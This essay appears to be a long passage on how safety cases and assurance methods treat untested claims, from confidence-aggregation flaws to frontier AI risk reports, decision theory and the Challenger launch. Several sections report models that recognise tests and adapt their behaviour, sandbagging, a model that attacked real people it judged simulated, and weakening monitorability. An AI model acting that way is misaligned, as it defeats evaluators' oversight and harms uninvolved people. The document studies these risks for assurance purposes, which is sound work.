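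The third row is closest to S2. Graydon and Holloway included it because a faulty proof may be better described as a lack of evidence than as evidence of failure. The sufficient share is 0.765 either way, so a reviewer who saw only that figure could not tell an untested claim from a known gap. The other two shares differ by only about 0.04.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) also discusses carrying several shares up an argument, using subjective logic in GSN. The shares would keep S2 visible only if the combining rule did not average them, because a completely uncommitted claim adds 0.05 to the average uncommitted share of 20 claims.

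Masking also occurred in methods that do not use a simple average. One method combines confidence in four safety requirements using a modified version of Dempster's rule. When Graydon and Holloway changed one requirement from very high to very low confidence, the share of belief assigned to "very high confidence" in the top claim fell only from 0.988 to 0.973.

A method by Cyra and Górski had the opposite weakness, because it multiplies beliefs. In one version of an example, the assessor was certain that 19 of 20 hazards were under control but had almost no support for the claim about the other. In another, the assessor was certain about four hazards and had high or very high confidence about the other 16. The method gave both versions "very low confidence", although only the first had a claim with almost no support.

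These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would mislead a reviewer in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with some implausible results might still be useful on average, but argue that its supporters need to show this. They found only two attempts. One was an experiment with 31 students, whose data the researchers used both to build and to assess the method. In the other, a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral.

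### Splitting and merging claims

An author can also change an average by dividing the claims differently. If S1 and S3 are at 0.95 and the untested S2 is at 0.5, the average is 0.80. If the author then splits S1 into ten subclaims, one for each kind of request, and enters 0.95 for each, the average rises to 0.91 without any new tests.

Graydon and Holloway tested the reverse change by merging the first 19 of their 21 hazards into one. The system and its evidence, including the faulty proof, stayed the same. They report that the sufficient share fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and that 0.868 was uncommitted, so the safety case went from acceptable to unacceptable.

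However, these figures contain a mistake, because they result from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. The method's own formula gives:

(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The insufficient share is 0.370 and the uncommitted share is 0.075. Merging the hazards therefore still makes a large difference, but the uncommitted share remains low, so this version would not clearly fail the test that the original passed.

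Another of their examples shows the same effect with correct arithmetic. Shuichiro Yamamoto's method scores claims from −2 for "strongly unsatisfied" to 2 for "strongly satisfied", with 0 for "unknown". A system with ten hazards scored 1.85 even though the only evidence about one of them was an engineer's opinion that it was probably not under control. Merging the other nine hazards into one lowered the score to 1.25. If nobody had examined the tenth hazard and the author had entered 0 for it, the original system would have scored 1.90, and the average would have hidden the untested claim.

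Bloomfield and Rushby consider such examples contrived. They argue that hazards usually divide naturally, and that splitting the evidence from a test would lower confidence in each part. The second argument is a good reply for S1 if confidence in S1 comes from the number of attempts. Each of the ten new subclaims would have only 30 attempts, and confidence in a failure rate of at most 1% would fall from 0.95 to 0.27, again with a uniform prior. But if experts choose the confidence figures by judgement, the figures need not fall.

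Weights based on risk are a better protection. If the ten new subclaims share S1's original weight, the average stays at 0.80. The developer still has to decide how much weight S2 deserves. If S2 carries a third of the risk, the untested monitor lowers the average to 0.80, but if it carries a twentieth, the average falls only to 0.93. A developer who has never tested the monitor may also know little about how many attackers would split up their requests.

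### An incomplete list of hazards

A side claim that the list of hazards is complete can also have too little influence. Graydon and Holloway examined a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each statement's probability depends on the statements linked to it. The network's top claim is that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated hazards A and B.

Lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A reviewer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still be 86% confident that the system was safe. One reason is that the network's creators let an incomplete list reduce the probability of adequate premises by at most 0.2, a value from a table they called "very arbitrary".

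Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by multiplying the combined confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side claim. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the side claim is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. This is a clear improvement, and it would also apply to the example's side claim that attackers have no fourth route. But it works only if the assessor doubts that the list of subclaims is complete, and people find it hard to notice what a list leaves out.

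### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply, published in December 2025, is that nobody should calculate confidence in an unsound argument. They accept that most methods, including their own new rules, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But in Assurance 2.0, an unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, so confidence is not calculated. In a revised report in March 2026, they repeated that their method is unaffected by Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

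This works well if the author has left S2 unsupported, because the other 19 subclaims can't compensate for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) follows the same order for a case about a company called RobotCorp. The assessors did not give confidence figures because the case was too immature, and some of its evidence did not exist yet.

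However, the method now depends on the judgement that S2 is unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a subclaim with low confidence "would surely not have been adjudged true". That is reasonable for a claim at 0.5, but less certain when an expert assigns 0.9 without a test, because reviewers would have no reason to question the claim from the figure alone.

Strong evidence elsewhere can hide an untested claim, as one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own illustrations shows. The top claim is that a piece of software is correct, and the argument relies on three main items: the specification (99% confidence), the test results (97%) and the test oracle (92%). The oracle's correctness is assumed without supporting evidence, but it still passes the check on logic and enters the calculation, which gives an average confidence of 96%.

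In their defence, Bloomfield and Rushby use the example to show how numbers can be used to find a weakness. They notice that low confidence in the oracle is lowering the average, so they add reviews of the oracle and a check that the specification is testable. This raises confidence in the oracle to 98%, and the average also becomes 98%. They say they made up these figures and that the relationships between them matter more than the values.

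But the weakness was visible only because the assumed confidence in the oracle was relatively low. If it had been 99%, the average would have been 98% from the start, about the same as after the extra work. The calculation helps reviewers find claims that experts doubt, which may not include the claims that nobody has tested.

The author could also mislabel S2 as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a residual doubt to represent a missing part of the argument if its risk is negligible. The check on logic ignores residual doubts, and assessors may leave them out of the calculation too. A reviewer who accepted the label without checking its justification would remove S2 from both stages.

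Deleting S2 would have the same effect. If the other 19 subclaims were at 0.95 and an assessor were 99% confident in the side claim that attackers have no other route, the assessor would calculate 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. This is slightly higher than the 0.93 from listing S2 honestly at 0.5.

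## How do safety arguments for frontier AI treat what was not tested?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly publish their safety arguments as long prose reports. Researchers have also written a few formal cases for such models. In both kinds of document, readers often have to work out from the wording what was not tested.

### A template for cyber risk

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out how a developer could argue that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks, even without safeguards. The developer describes risk models, each consisting of a type of attacker, a method and a target, and then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. In the worked example, a technical person who is not a security expert looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The tasks are capture-the-flag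 exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The claim holds if the model's help does not bring this person up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The template leaves a lot untested by design. It requires developers to evaluate only the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated skills, on the grounds that a model that cannot help with a basic attack probably cannot help with a harder one. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a model's abilities can be uneven, and the template gives developers no way to mark the harder attacks they ruled out by inference. Nobody can list completely new kinds of attack in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release and a protocol for taking the model offline.

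Each time the author divides a claim into parts, a side claim states that the parts cover everything. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence for some of these, such as outside validation of the list of risk models. They allow three others to stand as assumptions "unsupported by evidence":

- Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel.
- The choice of tasks and the scoring thresholds are the only aspects of the tasks that matter.
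- A test can understate a model's ability for only two important reasons: the testers did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately did badly, which is called sandbagging.

The first assumption is true by definition, but the other two could be false, and a developer could investigate them. For instance, a reviewer might find that the time limit on each task was too short, which would be a third aspect of the tasks. All three assumptions have the same label, so the reader has to work out which one is harmless.

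Goemans and colleagues also name eight defeaters, such as the possibility that a new kind of attack causes harm before anyone notices. They suggest ways to mitigate some of them and leave the others to whoever writes a full case. The template doesn't record the status of any defeater. This matters little in a template, which describes no real system, but a developer who copied the format would produce a case in which investigated doubts looked the same as uninvestigated ones. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the template treats claims as binary and any supported claim as 100% true. They suggest that later researchers assign probabilities instead.

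### A checklist and a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues took up this suggestion in 2025 by applying Assurance 2.0 to the template. Besides the seven-component calculation, they produced a checklist for finding doubts and a method for estimating how likely each doubt is to be justified.

The checklist has 19 questions about faulty reasoning, the future, completeness and cognitive biases, each with an example and a box to tick. Some might help with S2. One is whether the developer has considered different kinds of attacker, including organised groups, which might well run several accounts. But the checklist doesn't include whether anyone has tested each claim. The nearest question is whether the developer has set aside enough time to fill the remaining gaps. The developer in the example could therefore tick all 19 boxes while the monitor was still untested. Another question is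 only whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable, which a single sentence in the introduction would satisfy.

Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old, and gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. They gave more weight in the final figure to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

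They first tried the panel on 100 questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel and the humans disagreed most about complex political and organisational developments. This is a reason for caution in safety cases, because some of the eight doubts are of this kind, such as whether a company would shut down a profitable model.

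| Doubt about the cyber case | Panel's probability that it is justified |
|---|---|
| New attacks may outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% ± 6% |
| Evaluators may choose tasks under pressure | 66% ± 4% |
| A scheming model could get past fine-tuning | 19% ± 5% |

The other four probabilities lie between 62% and 73%. Barrett and colleagues regard the small spread as a benefit of the method, because human experts often differ widely. But the "± 6%" shows only how much the answer varied across ten runs of the panel. There was no monitoring system to test, so the 71% is the opinion of one language model, whose 50 copies share the same training. A reader who saw "71% ± 6%" in a safety case might reasonably mistake it for a measurement.

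Barrett and colleagues mainly intended the figures for deciding which doubts to investigate first, and the figures are easier to defend for that purpose. A wrong estimate then wastes some time, but someone still has to examine the doubt.

Barrett and colleagues also found that accepting a doubt about new kinds of attack as residual is difficult, because the developer has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer chose to monitor for such attacks because it could not foresee them, so it also cannot estimate the risk that monitoring will miss them. The researchers suggest arguing instead that the harm would stay within limits even if an attack got through.

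S2 is untested but testable, because a tester can describe an attack split over several accounts and stage one this week. But a claim about attacks that nobody has imagined may stay untested however much the developer spends. If a record uses the same word for both kinds of claim, a reviewer cannot tell which ones the developer could settle by testing.

### Eighteen doubts and seven labels

The most detailed list of doubts is in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Its invented company, RobotCorp, wants to use an AI agent to write code for robots, and part of its case reuses the argument from Google DeepMind's published case that the model is not able to scheme. A table lists 18 defeaters, with a status and a severity for each. Between them they have seven different statuses:

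| Status | Number of doubts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | Nobody has derived the figure in the top claim |
| Open, acknowledged | 6 | Tools and memory might add abilities that the evaluated model lacked |
| Acknowledged, unresolved | 2 | The agent may act faster than people can respond |
| Addressed, unresolved | 1 | Harm might arise without any stealth |
| Not resolved, but less important | 1 | The model may have abilities that no human has |
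| Open for one branch of the argument | 1 | The agent may use strategies that no human would |
| Superseded | 1 | A comparison between AI and human workers lacked evidence |

These labels show how far the discussion of each doubt has got, which is useful to the people working on the case, but not what evidence exists. For example, two doubts are labelled "open, acknowledged" even though one is untested and the other has an inconclusive result. The doubt about tools and memory is untested because it concerns conditions that the tests did not cover. The other doubt has an inconclusive result because the human results used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison came out the other way on two of the five tasks.

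The severity column is more informative. It rates the doubt about tools and memory as high and the one about noisy results as moderate. The entry on whether working with the agent will change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways adds that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve the doubt. The labels leave out this distinction between untested and untestable claims. The paper also warns that an open doubt is not a sign that the case will fail.

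RobotCorp's list of evidence is clearer than its list of doubts. Where evidence does not exist yet, the entry describes what needs to be collected and ends with "To be gathered", so it is clearly not a result. The cyber misuse case could do the same for S2 with the entry "detection rate for attacks split over 2, 5 and 20 accounts (to be gathered)". This would also commit the developer to a particular test.

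The numbers in RobotCorp's case are easier to misread. The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The case allocates half of this to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming. It leaves malice and mistakes to other safety cases outside the project, so three quarters of the permitted risk has a figure but no supporting argument. Engineers often, and reasonably, set a budget like this before they have any results. But a later reader who saw "less than 1 in 40,000" next to "mistakes" might assume that someone had shown it, when it is only a target.

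RobotCorp's use of DeepMind's argument also shows how a claim can lose its support when someone else adopts it. DeepMind's argument covers only severe harm from its own internal use of the model, monitored by its own staff and systems. The external reviewers took severe harm to mean losses of over $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp sets its limit at $10 million or a single death. DeepMind's claim is therefore largely untested for a customer like RobotCorp, even where DeepMind's evidence is good.

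### Risk reports from developers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the company that makes the Claude models, uses numbered claims with likelihoods in words. One of them is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed in the models covered. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Four subclaims support this:

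| Source of support | How likely it makes unknown misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training processes used | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four. This is legitimate if the four are largely independent, just as two separate checks on a program leave less doubt than one. If, for illustration, "unlikely" means a doubt of 0.1 and "somewhat unlikely" means 0.3, multiplying the four doubts gives 0.0009. If the alignment assessment added nothing, the result would be 0.009. If experience with earlier models also added nothing, it would be 0.09.

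If models behave well because they recognise a test, this would weaken the assessment of the current models and may also have made the earlier ones look better. Anthropic lists this possibility among its limitations, writing in the heading that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe".

The format otherwise improves on the template. The claim that the company has considered enough kinds of threat has its own number, so a reviewer can challenge it directly. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models and has a separate part on evaluations of that monitoring, where a reader would look for any test of a case like S2. An earlier report, on Claude Mythos Preview, was vaguer about monitoring. In its summary, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low and said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring", but did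 not specify what that coverage left out.

Developers also publish a long report, called a system card, on how they tested each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Three of its passages deal with uncertainty in different ways.

The first concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model. Readers can see that somebody looked into the question and that the answer is not settled.

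In the second passage, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. An argument from absent evidence is only as strong as the search behind it, and the sentence does not specify how long the search lasted or how skilled the testers were.

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and explains that this reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that the new model had done worse than the old one, because a single rating reflects both how bad the findings are and how much the developer knows.

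Outside reviewers can introduce the same ambiguity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, METR found the claim unsupported, but it did not find that the risk was high. According to the September system card, METR's later tests of Mythos 5.1 gave results consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

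### A safeguard that was not running

The August report also disclosed a gap that had gone unnoticed for almost a year. Anthropic uses screening classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from then until April 2026.

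This is S3 on a very large scale. It also resembles the Nimrod, whose safety case included a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have. Careful tests of how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed the problem, because a classifier can recognise them very well and still not be connected to one group of users. The claim that the safeguard covered that group was untested until somebody checked.

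Such a check takes little effort, because one or two trial requests like those in S3 would have shown that something was wrong. A developer could list every route by which requests reach a model and record when a trial request last went through each one. A route with no date would be untested. The list would still miss any route that nobody had thought to include, and people might forget routes such as contractors' chats.

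Testers can also be wrong about their own test. Anthropic found four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in which a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the open internet, although testers had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The same outside partner built all the evaluations involved. Authors rarely write down the side claim that the test environment is offline, which was false in these incidents.

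Anthropic then searched its records for other cases. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A search that finds the four known incidents is better evidence than a report that nothing else had come to light, because it gives some indication of how well the search works. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding every one would show with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of the total (0.05^(1/4)), so it could still miss about half. The search's designers also knew about the four in advance, which probably made them easier to find than an incident of some other kind.

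### Models that suspect a test

A successful test can provide little evidence if the participants know it is a test. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company holds a successful trial of its protocol for taking a dangerous model offline within a day. In a real emergency, however, managers might hesitate because of the cost. The trial would go equally well whether or not they would hesitate, so its success is almost no evidence that they would act promptly.

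AI models now create the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its newer models can also often tell when they are being tested.

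The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests when it believes they are real, but refuses every request it suspects is a test. Testers send it the 300 requests from S1. The table shows the probability that this unsafe model refuses all 300. It also shows how confident a reviewer should be that the model is safe after seeing 300 refusals, assuming the reviewer initially put the probability at 0.5 and a safe model would always refuse.

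| Share of requests the model suspects | Chance that the unsafe model refuses all 300 | Reviewer's confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4.8 million | Over 0.9999 |
| 43% | About 1 in 5,900 | 0.9998 |
| 96% | 55% | 0.65 |
| All | 100% | 0.5 |

If the model suspects a test in fewer than half of the 300 requests, they are still a very good test. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only about 12 really test the model, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate when it does not suspect a test rises from 0.99% to about 22%. If it suspects a test in all of them, the record would still show 300 attempts and no failures, but the claim would be as untested as S2.

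These are worst cases, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The effect of the suspicion on its behaviour matters more, but is harder to measure. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this effect than a count of suspicions does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal states connect awareness of a test to a definite choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older Claude models.

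In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema welcomes the effort behind these system card figures but objects that they do not show which way the choices changed or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reviewer who reads "43%" cannot tell whether the model behaved worse than it would in real use or better, which would make the audit too optimistic.

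The 43% and the 96% also measure different things. One counts audits in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, and the other counts cases in which the model only considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an even earlier figure of about 29% for transcripts in which Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The three figures should not be read as a trend, but Anthropic's own comparison, which used one method on several models, does show an increase.

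A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so a developer cannot rely on the model's written reasoning alone to judge whether a result is reliable. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that rates of test awareness were significant and "not always verbalized". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the UK institute's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. A monitor that passed its tests on last year's model may therefore need new tests, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

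Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too.

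The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought it was in a simulation. They found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. They saw similar behaviour in models from other companies. These findings weaken an argument a developer might make for setting such a result aside, that the model would not have attacked anyone it believed to be real.

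If a model suspects a test and behaves well, a reviewer learns little about what it does when it believes the situation is real, so the safety claim may have to stay inconclusive or even untested. An attack on someone is still a failure that the developer needs to explain, even if the model suspected a test.

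## What should a decision-maker do about an untested claim?

Once a reviewer has marked S2 as untested, somebody still has to decide whether the developer may release the model. That person has four main options:

- Treat the safeguard as absent. The developer assesses the model as if there were no monitor, and releases it only if the other safeguards are enough.
- Test before deciding. Testers stage split-up attacks, and the release waits for the results.
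- Restrict use. The developer releases the model only where a useless monitor could do little harm, for example to vetted customers with one account each.
- Accept the doubt. A named person signs a statement that nobody has tested the monitor, gives a reason for releasing the model anyway, and sets a date on which the permission ends.

The manager who signs accepts an unknown risk for a limited time, whereas someone who records a residual doubt in Assurance 2.0 calls the risk negligible. Without an end date, the manager's acceptance could become permanent, as the "Tolerable" rating did for the Nimrod's hot air duct.

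### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a release is worth 10 if its safeguard works and −50 if it doesn't, and holding the model back is worth 0. A perfect test costs 1. The developer is considering two safeguards:

- Nobody has tested safeguard A. It either always works or is useless, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is useless.
- Safeguard B has a long record. It fails at random in 10% of deployments, and no test can predict which ones.

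Both have the same probability of failing next time, so deploying either has the same expected value:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

If the developer tests A first and deploys it only if it works, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8. Testing B only confirms the 10% failure rate the developer already knows, so the developer would still deploy B and would have spent 1 on the test.

| Safeguard | Deploy now | Test first | Hold back |
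|---|---|---|---|
| A: untested | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| B: fails at random | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a test makes possible, before subtracting the test's cost. This value is 5 for A and 0 for B. The developer should therefore spend up to 5 on testing A, including the cost of any delay, but should spend money on B only to improve it or add a second safeguard.

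An imperfect test can also be worthwhile. If it always passes a working safeguard but also passes half of the useless ones, testing A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) − 1 = 5.5. An irrelevant test, such as trying the monitor in S2 only on attacks from single accounts, would be worth 3 at most.

The 10% for A is a guess, but the decision hardly depends on it. If the probability that A is useless is *p*, deploying is worth 10 − 60*p* and testing first is worth 9 − 10*p*. Testing the monitor first is the best choice for any *p* between 2% and 90%, so two engineers who put *p* at 5% and 60% should both choose it.

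The value of a test also grows with the number of deployments. Over 100 deployments, B would fail about ten times, whereas A would fail either every time or never. Testing A once would make the 100 deployments worth 899 on average, compared with 400 without the test. If the developer skipped the test but noticed the first failure and withdrew A immediately, the deployments would be worth 895, almost as much. Releasing a model and watching for trouble can therefore be reasonable when failures are obvious, but it is a poor plan for S2 because a useless monitor would raise no alert.

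### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A developer who can't justify a single value of *p* may be able to give only a range. Suppose that restricted use, meaning release to vetted customers, is worth 3 if the safeguard works and −5 if it doesn't. The table shows how each option's expected value changes from the lowest *p* to the highest.

| Option | *p* from 5% to 30% | *p* from 0% to 100% |
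|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 7 to −8 | 10 to −50 |
| Test first | 8.5 to 6 | 9 to −1 |
| Restrict use | 2.6 to 0.6 | 3 to −5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

One rule is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. Under this rule, the developer would test with the narrower range but hold back with the full range, because the safeguard might be useless and the test would then have wasted 1. A standard objection is that the most pessimistic probability determines the choice, however little reason anyone has to believe it. Here, the developer would refuse a perfect test to avoid a loss of only 1 because nobody knows anything about the safeguard, which is when a test is most useful.

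Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that pessimism is less arbitrary when attackers are looking for the weakest safeguard. The developer also needs only a little knowledge to avoid the problem, because the rule selects testing if the developer can justify putting *p* below 90%.

A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such options E-admissible. With the narrower range, only testing qualifies. With the full range, deploying, testing and holding back all qualify, so the rule gives almost no guidance. A manager who wanted to release the model could justify doing so under this rule by pointing out that *p* might be 1%.

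The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection to permissive rules. Suppose one bet loses $10 if a statement is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. But permissive rules allow someone who puts the statement's probability between 10% and 80% to refuse the first bet because the statement could be likely, then refuse the second because it could be unlikely. One reply is that a person who knows both bets are coming should evaluate them together.

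A third rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. Testing carries a loss of 1 but would otherwise lead to the right decision, so its regret is never more than 1. The maximum regret is 7 for restricting use, 10 for holding back and 50 for deploying. This rule therefore selects testing even with the full range. Critics object that adding an option can change how the rule ranks the others.

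Some claims can't be tested, such as those about attacks that nobody has imagined. For these claims, restricting use has the highest expected value when *p* is between about 13% and 38%. The developer should deploy if *p* is lower and hold back if it is higher.

### Should untested count as absent?

Treating an untested safeguard as absent puts the burden of proof on the developer. One argument for this is that the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. With the payoffs above, releasing the model without a test is better than holding it back only if *p* is below about 17%. The developer is also best able to run the test, and would otherwise have a reason to avoid it because it might show that the safeguard doesn't work.

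There are three main arguments against treating an untested safeguard as missing. The first is that it can misdirect repair work, since engineers may rebuild a working monitor before they add the missing filter in S3. This is a problem with the record more than with the decision, because the developer can decide as if there were no monitor and still record S2 as untested.

The rule can also block uses that carry little risk. For example, a trial with ten known employees hardly needs a monitor for attacks spread over many accounts. Allowing restricted use largely avoids this problem, because the developer can still release the model wherever it would be acceptable without the monitor.

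The hardest objection to answer is that the rule penalises honesty. Suppose one developer lists S2 as untested and has to delay its release, while a competitor never mentions split-up attacks and gets approval. Other developers will learn to leave such claims out. A reviewer can reduce this incentive by checking the case against an independent list of misuse routes and treating any route the case omits as untested. But the reviewer's list may have gaps too, and a developer who discloses a route missing from it would still be worse off than one who omits it.

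### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings had failed to seal in the cold. The night before, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight. In effect, Thiokol was proposing to restrict launches to temperatures for which there was some flight evidence.

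Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA then asked for more data to show that the cold itself could make the problem more serious. He said Thiokol's team in Utah asked for about five minutes to talk in private, took around half an hour, and then reported that the effect of temperature was "inconclusive, and therefore they recommended a launch". The commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked what "inconclusive" meant, since the company had advised against launching.

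The evidence was mixed, because hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. In an interview published by The Public's Radio, Brian Russell of Thiokol said his side had argued that the cold significantly increased the risk. But he said "you just can't" prove that the O-rings will fail, which put the engineers in "an absolute lose situation". Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who reversed his recommendation, testified that his team had ended up trying to prove that the booster would not work.

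If NASA had instead required proof that the O-rings would seal in such cold weather, the same inconclusive evidence would have led it to postpone the launch. Waiting for a warmer day would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew.

The Presidential Commission also found that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation, its engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of O-ring problems. The Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. A rule that untested conditions count as unsafe would have helped only if somebody had told them that the conditions were untested.

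### Protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic also had inconclusive evidence about a serious risk, but it took the more cautious option. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 protections, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach this threshold. That involved four steps:

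- identify the most likely and most serious threats
- test whether the model had the necessary skills
- test it without safety training, so that refusals could not hide its abilities
- forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests

Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not make this case. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

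Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them but "could not rule out the need". The model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some relevant tasks, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The claim that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring these protections had therefore been tested, but the results were inconclusive.

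Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides the policy. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start improving them.

The drawbacks seem to have been modest, which made caution easier. The new classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but they covered a narrow range of topics, and vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date for settling the question.

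A precaution taken because a claim is untested can itself be untested. Anthropic relied on such a precaution for the contractors whose chats bypassed the classifiers.

### How Anthropic's policy has changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had promised to do this for models of this strength, even if they had not crossed the threshold.

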